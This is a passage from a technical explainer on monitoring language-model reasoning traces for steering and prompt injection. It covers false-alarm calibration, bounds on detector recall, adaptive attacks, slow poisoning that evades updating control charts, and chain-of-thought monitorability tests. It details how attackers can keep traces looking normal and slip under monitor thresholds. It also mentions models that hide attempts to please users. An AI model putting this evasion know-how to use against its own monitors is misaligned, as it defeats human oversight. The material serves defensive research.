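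The quality of the signal mattered more than the choice of statistic. The monitors caught less than 80 per cent of harmful cases when they used LLaMA Guard's scores on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful output. They caught nearly all harmful cases on another set, where they used a verifier trained to detect harm token by token.

Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the mathematics verifier with Mistral-7B's own token log-probabilities, which take almost no extra computation. They scored each step by the log-probability of its least likely token. Near a 30 per cent false-alarm target, monitors using the verifier caught more than 90 per cent of wrong answers, while those using log-probabilities caught about 50 per cent. Flagging 30 per cent of solutions at random would catch 30 per cent of wrong answers. Averages over the full token distribution did no better than the least-likely-token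 score.

This result adds to the doubts about using surprisal on a model's own trace, but the experiments did not test steering or STAR's comparison with and without the prompt. Their strictest target was 5 per cent, so they provide no evidence about which method is best at 0.01 per cent.

*Learn then Bet* (2026) also builds the false-alarm limit into the monitor's training, then calibrates the resulting signal on separate data. This could make the signal better suited to strict limits, but a builder would still need just as many normal traces to check that the monitor meets them.

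### Telling a changed scorer from changed traffic

A threshold can go out of date after calibration because the model that produces the scores may change. Li (2026) studied this problem in *Who Drifted*, looking at products whose operators use a language model as a judge. If the average score falls, the product may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter.

Li first tested a rolling z-test that compares recent scores with a baseline at every new observation, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per test. The paper describes this as the usual industry practice. In streams where nothing changed, it raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs on one dataset and 67 per cent on the other. Each stream had 1,200 items with a test observation at every fifth item, so the test had up to 240 chances to raise a false alarm. An e-process on the same observations raised false alarms in 3 per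 cent of runs.

To find out what has changed, Li sets aside 200 items with human scores and has the current judge re-score one of them after every few new items. Neither the items nor the human scores change, so a worse product cannot affect the gap between judge and human. One e-process watches this gap, and another watches the scores on new items. The verdict depends on which raises an alarm first:

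- If only the new items trigger an alarm, the verdict is that the product has changed.
- If the fixed items trigger an alarm, the verdict is that the judge has changed, provided their alarm comes before the other one or within a set waiting period after it.

The waiting period matters because a stricter judge also lowers the scores on new items and can set off that alarm first. Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt in 120 runs on a dataset of assistant responses. The method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 runs with a waiting period of 50 items, and in 10 runs with a waiting period of 300. On a second dataset, of summaries, the stricter prompt changed the scores more, and the longer waiting period reduced these errors from 5 to 0.

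The fixed items also need frequent checks. In another test, with 50 fixed items and a check only at every twentieth new item, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the product. With 200 fixed items and a check at every fifth new item, there were no such errors on that dataset. In a separate test with a real update to the judge model, the 200-item version detected the change in all 60 runs on the responses and 50 of 60 on the summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the alarm for product changes was designed to respond only to falling scores.

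If the product and the judge change together, Li's rule flags only the judge. An operator who sees this flag still has to check the product after recalibrating the judge.

Builders of trace detectors can use the same idea by saving a fixed set of prompts and normal traces and re-scoring them regularly. If the saved traces' scores move, the scoring model or its software has changed. If only the scores of new traces move, the traffic or the model that writes the traces has changed. STAR uses the same model to write and score traces, so an update could change both functions at once. Re-scoring the saved traces would then show that the threshold needs recalibration, but not whether the new model also writes differently.

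### Traffic unlike the calibration data

All of these guarantees concern normal traces like those the builder used for calibration, or normal traces that follow the assumed distribution. Suppose a chart has a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.01 per cent on English arithmetic questions. If 1 per cent of the traffic then consists of contracts in another language, and the chart flags 5 per cent of those, the overall rate rises to

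$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0006,$$

or 0.06 per cent. A million traces would produce about 600 false alarms instead of 100, nearly all from a small group of users.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, state these conditions for a monitor that checks whether a model server returns the tokens it should. The monitor estimates how often certain mismatches occur in normal responses and feeds the results into an e-process. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha + \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the chance that the calibration estimates are too low. If both are 0.5 per cent, the limit is 1 per cent over an unlimited number of responses.

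That limit holds only if the distribution of prompts, the model and the serving software are the same as during calibration. According to Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, a shift in the prompts, or prompts chosen in response to earlier results, may require recalibration. The guarantee from Ville's inequality has no time limit, but it depends on the description of normal traffic staying correct.

An adversary can deliberately break the assumption by finding a type of harmless prompt that often triggers the detector, then sending many prompts of that type until the reviewers stop paying attention. The false-alarm guarantee then fails even though none of those traces is steered.

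The guarantees also don't ensure any level of recall, since a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies all of them. Schirmer and colleagues' method can instead use known unsafe examples to set a threshold that limits missed detections. This assumes that future unsafe cases resemble the known ones, which is a poor assumption when an attacker chooses the future cases. A low limit on missed detections also led to many false alarms in their experiments.

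A valid bound may not cover the error the operator cares about. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses Ville's inequality to decide when a model can stop reasoning. The inequality limits how often the evidence crosses its threshold when the signal has no systematic drift, but not how often the model stops early and gives a wrong answer. A bound on a trace detector has the same limitation, because unusual measurements need not mean an attack.

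### A cheap gate before an expensive check

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tested CPD Online as a gate, with two versions of LLaMA Guard checking only the prompts it flagged. They used a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2 per cent) were attacks. The system flagged a prompt only if both the gate and the guard did.

The gate cut calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard by 42.2 per cent and to the second by 33.8 per cent. F1 was 0.82 and 0.73 with the gate, compared with 0.81 and 0.73 for the guards alone. The best gates based on average surprisal in a window cut calls by only 18.2 and 13.5 per cent.

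These savings depend on rounding. Alshaalan and Rodrigues rounded F1 to two decimal places and, among the gate thresholds tied for the best score, chose the one with the largest savings. At the thresholds with the highest unrounded F1, the savings were 22.3 and 16.7 per cent. They also chose the thresholds by a sweep over the same stream they used to measure the savings, so the savings on new traffic could be lower.

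In the first case, the gate's threshold was so loose that it sent 58 per cent of all prompts to the guard. A gate only has to clear some harmless prompts, using little compute, without missing many attacks.

For the first guard with the gate, precision was 0.81 and recall 0.82, so the system caught about 594 of the 724 attacks and wrongly flagged about 139 of the 16,573 harmless prompts, a false-alarm rate of 0.84 per cent. Precision would be much lower if only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack. The table shows this by applying the same recall and false-alarm rate to a million prompts with 100 attacks.

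| System | Precision in the test | Real alarms per million | False alarms per million | Precision at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 | 77% | 85 | 11,100 | 0.8% |
| LLaMA Guard 1 with gate | 81% | 82 | 8,400 | 1.0% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | 81% | 67 | 6,900 | 1.0% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 with gate | 81% | 65 | 6,700 | 1.0% |

The gate would still avoid about 420,000 calls to the first guard, or about 64 hours of processing at 0.55 seconds per call. But only about 1 per cent of the alarms would be real attacks. If a person spent five minutes checking each alarm, finding the 82 attacks would take about 700 hours.

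In principle, two stages with modest requirements can reach a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent if, for example, a gate flags 5 per cent of normal traces and a second check wrongly confirms 0.2 per cent of those. However, a builder can't estimate the 0.2 per cent by testing the second check on ordinary traffic, because the two stages may make mistakes on the same traces.

The figures for the first guard suggest that the gate and the guard tend to make errors on the same harmless prompts. The gate held back about 44 per cent of the harmless prompts, so the guard's false alarms should have fallen by about the same proportion if the two made errors independently. They fell by only about a quarter, evidently because the harmless prompts that got through the gate were also harder for the guard.

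The builder therefore has to measure the second check on normal traces that the gate has flagged. By the rule of three, showing that its false-alarm rate is at most 0.2 per cent takes about 1,500 of these traces with no false alarms. If the gate flags 5 per cent of normal traces, collecting 1,500 flagged ones takes about 30,000 normal traces, as many as a single detector would need. The gate still reduces the work, because the labour-intensive second check has to run on only one trace in 20.

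## Testing against attackers who keep the trace looking normal

Recall is measured on attacks that researchers collected or wrote before the test. But an attacker who knows about the detector can keep changing the attack until the steered traces resemble normal ones.

### A limit for every detector

Suppose a model answers 59 to the library question in 1 per cent of normal runs, through ordinary slips in its reasoning. An ideal attacker would raise this share to 90 per cent by making those runs more frequent without changing the reasoning in them. The steered traces would contain the same slips in the same proportions, and no catalogues.

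The limit that follows is a calculation, not an experimental result. Let $P(r)$ be the normal probability of a trace $r$, including its answer, and let $Q(r)$ be its probability under steering. For traces that end in 59,

$$Q(r) = \frac{0.90}{0.01}\,P(r) = 90\,P(r),$$

and for all others $Q(r) = (0.10/0.99)\,P(r)$, or about a tenth of $P(r)$. No trace is more than 90 times likelier than before. If a detector flags trace $r$ with probability $d(r)$, its recall is

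$$R = \sum_r Q(r)\,d(r) \;\le\; 90\sum_r P(r)\,d(r) = 90\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate on normal traces for the same question. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector catches at most 9 per cent of the steered traces. It makes no difference whether the detector is a control chart, a language model or a human reviewer, provided the verdict depends only on the trace and the answer. Even reaching the limit requires knowing which answer the attacker wants.

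Recall therefore can't be more than 90 times the false-alarm rate. If one trace in 10,000 contained an attack, fewer than 1 per cent of alarms would be real.

The limit depends heavily on how often the model gives the attacker's answer without steering. The table shows the recall of the best possible detector when steering raises that rate to 90 per cent.

| Normal share of the attacker's answer | Largest rise in any trace's probability | Best recall at 0.1% false alarms | Best recall at 0.01% false alarms |
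|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 90 times | 9% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 times | 90% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 times | 90% | 90% |

An attacker who wants the model to make a common mistake could in principle go almost undetected. An attack that makes an agent email private files to a stranger is harder to hide, because the model hardly ever does that otherwise.

Real attackers also fall short of the ideal because they must use a prompt, which changes the wording and reasoning as well as the answer. The attacks in STAR's main test made models write triggers and markers that would hardly ever appear otherwise. The "nudged reasoning" in *Thought Branches* comes closer, since its biased sentences seemed fairly typical of the model's writing. But nobody has shown that a prompt can exactly reproduce the natural mix of wrong traces.

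A detector can also exceed the limit by using more than the trace, such as the prompt or the model's hidden states. STAR uses the prompt, but this would help little here. For a trace that ends in 59, the ideal steering prompt raises the sum of STAR's token scores by $\ln 90$, or 4.5 nats, compared with a clean prompt. That is well below the alarm threshold of 8.5, even before the allowance is subtracted, so the attack would seldom cause an alarm unless the trace was already close to one.

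### Lorden's relation from the attacker's side

The same ideal attack shows how little evidence a steered trace might contain. Averaged over steered traces, the log-likelihood ratio for the whole trace is

$$0.9\ln 90 + 0.1\ln\frac{0.10}{0.99} \approx 3.8 \text{ nats}.$$

By Lorden's relation, the detection delay is about $\ln\gamma / D$ tokens, where $\gamma$ is the average run length on normal data and $D$ is the KL divergence per token. With a run length of a million tokens, an alarm requires about $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$ nats of evidence. One trace from the ideal attacker provides less than that, however long it is. Four steered traces on the same question would provide about 15 nats, so pooling them could trigger an alarm.

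For a trace of 5,000 tokens, the relation gives

$$D = \frac{13.8}{5{,}000} \approx 0.003 \text{ nats per token}.$$

A weaker shift would usually go undetected, because the alarm would, on average, come after the trace had ended. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 0.003 nats corresponds to a shift of 0.07 standard deviations. A better statistic can't remove this limit. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews a result by Tze Leung Lai that gives the same lower bound on any procedure's average delay, as the run length grows.

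For comparison, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) estimates a divergence of about 3.5 nats per token when a model starts to make things up, using 33 measurements at each token. By Lorden's relation, a detector with a run length of a million could catch that change in about four tokens. The 3.5-nat estimate treats the 33 measurements as unrelated, so it may be too high. Still, it is more than a thousand times the 0.003 nats that a careful attacker would have to stay under.

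Lorden's relation treats the size of the shift as fixed while the run length grows. An attacker who knows the run length can choose the shift to suit it. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analysed this case and found that, for weak shifts, the delay is closer to

$$\frac{\ln(\gamma D)}{D}.$$

With a run length of a million, this reaches 5,000 tokens at about 0.0015 nats per token, half the earlier figure. The attacker can use fewer nats per token than Lorden's relation implies, but over 5,000 tokens they still add up to about 7 nats. The ideal attacker needs only 3.8 nats to raise the probability of the wrong answer from 1 to 90 per cent.

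A run length of a million tokens would flag about one in 200 normal traces of this length. A false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent requires a run length of about 50 million tokens, which lets the attacker use up to 0.0023 nats per token. Stricter control of false alarms therefore lets a patient attacker use more nats per token.

In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025), Ramtin and colleagues also study how much damage such an attacker could do, defining damage as the size of the shift multiplied by the average delay. Their formulas for run length and delay match Siegmund's approximation without its correction for overshoot. The table applies these formulas to a run length of a million, with a CUSUM designed for each shift. The last column caps the delay at the end of a 5,000-token trace.

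| Shift, in standard deviations | Average delay, in tokens | Damage with no time limit | Most damage in 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 299 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.05 | 4,911 | 246 | 246 |
| 0.01 | 60,500 | 605 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 564,000 | 564 | 5 |

When an attack has no time limit, tiny shifts do the most damage. Ramtin and colleagues prove that, for long run lengths, the most damaging shift is on the order of $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ and the damage grows as $\sqrt{\gamma}$. In a short trace, an attacker does best with a shift just small enough to go undetected until the trace ends. An agent that runs for weeks is much more exposed than a model that answers one question.

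This measure suits harm that builds up gradually, such as an agent leaking one file at a time. It suits the library trace poorly, because a single false premise there does all the harm at once. Intermittent attacks can also evade a CUSUM, and *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) points out that they work especially well when strict false-alarm limits have raised the threshold.

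### STAR's adaptive test

Park and colleagues tested STAR against one adaptive attack, a variant of the symbol-trigger attack aimed at the ten-token warm-up. They ran it on all 20 combinations of four models and five question sets. In two of these the attack never worked, so there was nothing to detect.

The AUROC stayed above 0.93 in 13 of the remaining 18 combinations. It fell to 0.46 for Qwen3 8B on CSQA and to 0.54 for Llama 3.3 70B on StrategyQA, which is about as good as guessing. Attack success had also dropped in these two cases, by 87 and 39 percentage points respectively. Park and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot evade STAR without losing the ability to steer the model.

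That conclusion depends on looking at success and detection separately. The attacker wants to succeed and escape detection, so the more useful figure is the share of attempts that do both. The recall figures seem to cover only successful attacks, because recall for Llama 3.3 70B on StrategyQA was 0.33 per cent, or one in 300, and a success rate of 60 per cent is 300 out of 500 attempts. If so, multiplying the success rate by the share of successful attacks missed gives the last column below. Each cell shows the standard attack first and the adaptive one second, with false alarms at 5 per cent.

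| Model and questions | Attack success | Recall | Successful and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, StrategyQA | 97% → 99.8% | 100% → 25% | 0% → 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, StrategyQA | 99% → 60% | 99% → 0.3% | 0.6% → 60% |
| Qwen3 8B, CSQA | 95% → 8% | 100% → 7% | 0% → 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Letter | 99.8% → 28% | 41% → 16% | 59% → 23% |
| Qwen3 32B, Letter | 89% → 38% | 66% → 85% | 31% → 6% |
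| Qwen3 8B, Letter | 63% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

The first row contradicts the claimed trade-off. The attack's success rate rose slightly, while the detector's recall fell by three-quarters and its AUROC dropped to 0.81. In the second row, the adaptive attack succeeded somewhat less often than the standard one, but the standard attack almost always triggered an alarm. The adaptive attack produced undetected wrong answers about a hundred times as often.

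The attack's success rate also fell in cases where the attack became no harder to detect. For Qwen3 8B on ASDiv, it dropped from 60 to 3 per cent, yet the AUROC was still 0.9998. The change to the attack often seems only to have made it worse at steering the model, so these results provide little evidence about how much success a better-designed attack would have to give up to avoid detection.

Some of the other recall figures are unreliable. For Qwen3 32B, Park and colleagues list a recall of 51.46 per cent on both GSM8K and ASDiv, with AUROCs of 0.980 and 0.996. A detector with that recall at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate can't have an AUROC above 0.976. The repeated figure looks like a copying error, and Llama 3.3 70B also has a single recall figure repeated across the two sets.

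One attack can expose a weakness, but it can't show that every attacker faces a trade-off. The ideal attacker from the earlier calculation would succeed 90 per cent of the time and barely change STAR's scores. To rule out such an attacker, Park and colleagues would need to show that no prompt can steer a model in this way, or at least that a serious search fails to find one.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

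In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such a search against 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injections and others to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden content from a model. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence and used more computing power, success rates exceeded 90 per cent against most of the defences.

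Four of the 12 defences were detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe. An automated search that received each detector's score as feedback succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent against the fourth. Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, so lowering the threshold to catch them would have flagged many more harmless texts. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

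Human attackers did even better than the automated search. More than 500 people took part in an online contest, and together they beat every defence in every scenario they tried. The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases on a subset where Nasr and colleagues compared the two.

Knowledge of the defence also made attacks more successful. One defence runs the model twice, under different instructions, and compares its actions. The automated search beat it 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of how it worked and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge.

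None of the 12 defences was a control chart on a reasoning trace, so these success rates don't carry over to STAR. But STAR's adaptive test was much weaker than the tests of those defences, because it used a single attack, which got no feedback from the detector's scores. Similarly, neither adaptive attack in the tests of hidden-state probes tried to lower the probes' scores. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, which are easy to deploy and can stop unsophisticated attackers.

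### Accumulating weak evidence

An attacker can also spread weak hostile instructions over many steps of a task. In *Amplify, Don't Create*, published in June 2026, J. Alex Corll tested whether a CUSUM can detect this in tool-using agents.

An existing detector scored each event in an agent's work, such as a message or a tool's output, from 0 to 1, with an alarm threshold of 0.50 for a single event. Corll's CUSUM kept a running total of these scores, subtracting from each an allowance equal to the median score in harmless records, about 0.43. The highest total in a record was its "persistence". Corll then inserted several weak hostile instructions, usually four, into each of a set of records, and harmless text into others as a control. Corll measured how much the insertions raised each record's persistence, which removes differences between the original records.

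| | Sending code to an attacker's repository | Other file, download and shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the comparison | 4, from 3 tasks | 3 |
| Allowance | 0.4295 | 0.4285 |
| Median score of hostile insertions | 0.437 | 0.416 |
| AUROC for the rise in persistence | 0.708 | 0.167 |

The difference comes from the allowance. An event that scores 0.48 adds about 0.05 to the total, so several can produce a visible rise, while an event that scores 0.42 adds nothing, however often it occurs. In the second group of tasks, the detector gave hostile and harmless actions nearly the same scores, and the three attacks did not raise persistence at all. The harmless insertions raised it a little, which is why the AUROC fell below 0.5.

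Corll tried allowances from 0.25 to 0.50 on the second group, and none fixed the problem. Accumulation can amplify weak evidence only if the individual scores contain some. In the first group, the rise in the highest single score had an AUROC of only 0.417, which suggests that the running total had picked up something that no single event showed.

With only four attacks and six harmless controls, the result is only suggestive. An AUROC of 0.708 means that the attack had the larger rise in 17 of the 24 attack-control pairs, and two of the controls rose more than two of the attacks did. Corll also warns against counting repeated runs as separate evidence. Running four models on the same three tasks would give 12 runs, but they would share much of the same structure as well as the tasks.

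The attacks in this study were not fully adaptive, because the program that wrote them could query only a different detector. An attacker who could query the detector being tested might keep every score below the allowance. STAR could in principle be evaded the same way, because its allowance of 2 nats lets a prompt make each token up to $e^2$ (about 7.4) times more likely without raising the total above zero.

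### References that follow the traffic

A chart with a fixed reference eventually becomes outdated, so an operator may prefer one that updates from recent data. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared the two kinds of chart on a simulated group of five language-model agents. The agents questioned one another and stored the answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and 10 had answers that changed over time. At each step, a monitor reduced all the agents' responses to one number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart.

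The fixed chart's limits were based on steps 100 to 300. It raised repeated alarms while the agents learned new answers, which they were supposed to do. The updating chart's limits were based on the latest 200 steps, and it raised few alarms.

Helm and colleagues then had one agent start giving planted responses after step 400, with the rate rising to 75 per cent. The updating chart signalled clearly when the rate rose within 10 steps, but when the rise took 800 steps, the limits moved along with the attack and the chart hardly reacted. In the slow attack, the other agents' accuracy declined gradually and settled at a lower level than after the fast one.

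The arithmetic behind this is simple. If the average jumps by $\delta$ and the reference window covers $w$ steps, then $t$ steps later the jump appears to be only

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{t}{w}\right),$$

because shifted values have filled part of the window. With a window of 200 steps, the jump looks half its true size after 100 steps and disappears after 200. A CUSUM with the same moving reference has this problem too. It keeps the evidence it gathered while the window was filling, but an attacker who moves slowly enough never lets that evidence build up.

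Helm and colleagues turn this into a theorem about updating Shewhart charts. It rests on these assumptions:

- Normal values of the monitored number are independent and follow one continuous distribution without heavy tails.
- Up to a certain limit, the expected effect on the group is proportional to the expected number of planted responses.
- The effect becomes more predictable as the number of hostile agents grows.
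- The effect on the monitored number at each step shrinks as planted responses become rarer.

Under these conditions, an attacker with enough hostile agents can schedule planted responses to shift the group by any amount below a ceiling in a finite time, while keeping the probability of an alarm at each step as close as they like to the normal false-alarm rate. The proof spreads a constant expected number of planted responses over more and more windows, so the total effect stays the same while the change within any one window shrinks towards zero. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) calls attacks that leave the alarm rate unchanged "hidden attacks", as distinct from attacks that cause no alarms.

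Helm and colleagues acknowledge that independence did not hold in their simulations, though they expect the result to extend to some kinds of dependent data. They also assume the link between planted responses and the monitored number rather than deriving it from how agents behave.

A second theorem is that updating charts let slow adversaries through, while fixed charts flag legitimate learning. The theorem also includes the claim that fixed charts detect adversarial drift, but the proof doesn't cover it. By Lorden's relation, a fixed chart can also miss a small enough shift for a long time. Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor of any kind can both tolerate legitimate change and catch every adversary.

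They also simulated much larger groups, with simple rules in place of the language models. In one set of runs, 100 hostile agents among 100,000 spread a planted answer to 57 per cent of the others, and alarms were no more common than in clean runs. In another, with fewer questions in circulation, a single hostile agent spread the answer to everyone, but alarms were 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent in groups of 1,000 or more.

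A detector with a fixed reference for each trace avoids the problem with a moving window, but recalibrating on recent traffic can bring it back. The strict thresholds discussed earlier depend on the one or two highest totals among thousands of traces, so a single undetected attack in the calibration sample could set the new threshold and let similar attacks pass. Operators can reduce this risk by reading the few traces that determine the threshold and comparing each new threshold with one from an older, checked sample.

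### A test protocol

These results suggest the following test for a detector of steered traces:

1. Fix the detector and its threshold before the attacks begin, and measure the false-alarm rate on separate normal traces. Include long prompts and unusual but legitimate instructions.
2. Write down what the attacker wants, can access and can spend. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers with full access to the model, those who get its output probabilities and those who get only its text. Assume in each case that the attacker knows how the detector works, and report results with and without access to its score.
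3. Use several kinds of adaptive attack in a closed test system, including attempts by skilled people. An attempt counts as a full success only if the model gives the attacker's answer and the detector raises no alarm.
4. Check the successes by hand. Nasr and colleagues found that the models researchers use to judge success can themselves be fooled.
5. Record both outcomes for every attempt, so that readers can see how many attacks succeeded undetected, succeeded with an alarm, failed with an alarm or failed unnoticed. Give the result for the best attack as well as the average, because a real attacker will reuse whatever works.
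6. If the reference updates, run some attacks slowly across several updates, and start some of them while the operator is still collecting the first reference sample.
7. Count independent tasks, not runs, when estimating uncertainty.
8. Measure the damage done before each alarm, and the full damage when there is no alarm.

If every attack in a test fails, this shows only that these attackers did not succeed with the time and access they had. The report should therefore state how many attempts they made and how much computing power they used.

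*Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* proposes comparing detectors for industrial control systems by the trade-off between false alarms and the harm from undetected attacks. If two detectors have the same average time between false alarms, the better one lets an undetected attacker do less damage. The last measurement could be presented the same way.

Ranking detectors by the total harm that attacks still cause can reverse a ranking based on recall. Suppose 100 attacks each try to make an agent forward ten private files, one per step. Two detectors have the same false-alarm rate, and an alarm from either stops the agent. Detector A catches 90 of the attacks, after eight files on average, so 720 files leak from those attacks and 100 from the ten it misses. Detector B catches 70, after one file on average, so 70 files leak from those attacks and 300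 from the 30 it misses. Detector B has the lower recall, but 370 files leak in total, compared with 820 for detector A.

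## Reading the flagged traces

An alarm on the steered library trace gives the operator a score and a position near the start of step 3, but it doesn't show where the catalogues came from. To find out whether the user mentioned them or an attacker planted them, someone has to read the trace alongside the model's input.

Operators usually give this job to another language model first, because people are slow and expensive. As AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, monitoring can trigger automated safeguards or a review by a person. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government.)

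### What to ask the second model

The second model must be given a question to answer and text to read. OpenAI compared three kinds of monitor on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. According to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, one monitor read the inputs and the trace, another read the inputs, actions and outputs, and a third read everything. OpenAI uses the third in production. A monitor for steered traces needs the inputs, because the contradiction in the library trace is visible only when the trace is compared with the question in the input.

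A vague question such as "Is this suspicious?" invites false alarms. Llama 3.3 70B rejected nearly all of the legitimate but odd-looking records in *AgentDrift* for this kind of reason. More specific questions give the monitor less room to react to tone:

1. Which statements does the answer or the next action depend on?
2. Does each of them follow from an earlier step, or does it come from the input? Quote the passage.
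3. Who supplied that passage: the operator, the user or an outside source?
4. Was that source entitled to change the task in this way?

For the library trace, the monitor should pick out the sentence about catalogues, find it on the web page and report that the user never mentioned catalogues. A person can check the quotation in seconds. The operator's software should label the source of each passage, so that the monitor doesn't have to infer the source from the text, which an attacker could have written to look like a system instruction.

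The monitor also reads the attacker's text and can be fooled by it, as the judge models in Nasr and colleagues' tests sometimes were. The monitor should therefore have no tools, and the software should accept nothing from it except a verdict and quotations.

Researchers reported in June 2026 that models are only modestly able to detect edits to their own reasoning. This limits the value of having the original model check its own trace, although doing so would take fewer resources. Steering may be even harder for the model to detect than edits, because the model generates every word of a steered trace itself.

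### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (ICML 2026), by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, tests how well a second model can read a trace. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, so the result depends on the monitor as well as the model. The study uses three kinds of evaluation, with 13 evaluations across 24 environments.

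| Kind | Set-up | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Run the model with and without a change to its input, such as a hint | Signs that the change influenced the answer |
| Process | Choose a problem with few valid solutions, which experts list in advance | The steps that the model used |
| Outcome-property | Measure a property of the output, such as cheating on a coding task | Signs of that property |

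The main score is the product of two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate}).$$

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. But very different monitors can get the same score. One with 99 per cent recall and 18 per cent false alarms scores 0.81, and so does one with 82 per cent recall and 1 per cent false alarms. When attacks are rare, only the second would be very useful, so an operator needs to know both rates.

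Intervention evaluations are the closest of the three to a test of steering, but they are hard to score. Suppose the model answers 59 in 10 per cent of runs without the planted page and in 80 per cent with it. The page then accounts for at least

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.10}{0.80} = 87.5\%$$

of the wrong answers in the second group, but nobody knows which ones. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines an outcome as caused by an intervention if it happens with the intervention and would not have happened without it. A single trace can't settle that, since the same run never happens both ways. Guan and colleagues therefore give full marks for recall on a question if the monitor flags at least the required share of the wrong answers, whichever ones it flags.

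This scoring is too generous when the intervention has little effect. If the page raises the share of 59s from 10 to 11 per cent, a monitor gets a perfect score by flagging one in 11 of the 59s. Guan and colleagues exclude such questions. Their April 2026 release of most of the datasets, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, added a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to questions dominated by noise.

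In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they read the trace than when they saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI describes most of the reasoning models it tested as fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. One exception was Scruples, a test of whether a model reveals that it is trying to please the user, where monitorability was very low.

Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. But it needed more compute to answer and was slightly less capable, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

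Longer traces also raise a control chart's false-alarm rate, so an operator who makes the model reason for longer has to reset the threshold.

Stronger monitors did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning improved performance faster when the monitor could read the trace. Follow-up questions also helped, especially when the model's original reasoning was short. The model answered a question, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint, with the original prompt, trace and answer still in its context. The new trace was more informative to the monitor than the new answer, which suggests that the models' reasoning was more candid than their replies to the user. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. In a steered conversation, the attacker's text would also remain in context during the follow-up and could influence the model's response.

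### Limits of the tests

Researchers who reran the released evaluations in August 2026 argued that measuring monitorability is still an open problem. They tested hints on three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The hint effect was strong enough to count on only 3 to 5 per cent of 500 MATH problems (about 15 to 25 on average) and 16 to 17 per cent of 445 GPQA science questions. The questions that count also differ between models, so a higher score for one model may only mean that its questions were easier to monitor.

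The outcome-property tests had a different fault, which was that they counted some honest solutions as cheating. In one, a coding task had requirements that were supposed to be impossible to meet, so any program that passed all the checks counted as cheating. But one model wrote a valid 93-character program for a task with a 96-character limit. If the monitor had correctly found no cheating there, the scoring would have marked it wrong. When the researchers stopped counting honest solutions and defensible changes as cheating, the monitor's g-mean (the square root of the score above) rose by about 17 percentage points on the tasks that limited program length.

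The same critics argue that only outcome-property tests show how well monitoring detects misbehaviour, because the other kinds measure how well a model communicates. The objection is fair if the worry is a model with bad aims of its own. For steered traces, intervention tests matter more, because the monitor has to recognise the influence of text that someone inserted. Their weakness is that a professor's hint about a multiple-choice answer is a poor substitute for a serious attack.

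Shiromani and Richter (2026) found in *A False Average* that good overall accuracy can hide failures on cases where the reasoning is the main clue, and that evidence from outside the trace helps. Suppose a monitor catches 98 per cent of 800 attacks that are obvious from the model's actions, and 40 per cent of 200 that are not. Its overall recall is 86 per cent. But a simple rule on actions might have caught most of the 800 anyway, so the 40 per cent is a better measure of what the monitor adds.

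In METR's clue experiments, traces mostly revealed an influence when the model needed to write in order to act on it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports exceptions on two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B. On some questions, these models reached the hinted answer only when they reasoned in writing, so they can't simply have settled on it beforehand and then made up a justification. The monitor still did not get a perfect score on these cases.

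### Reasoning that models no longer write down

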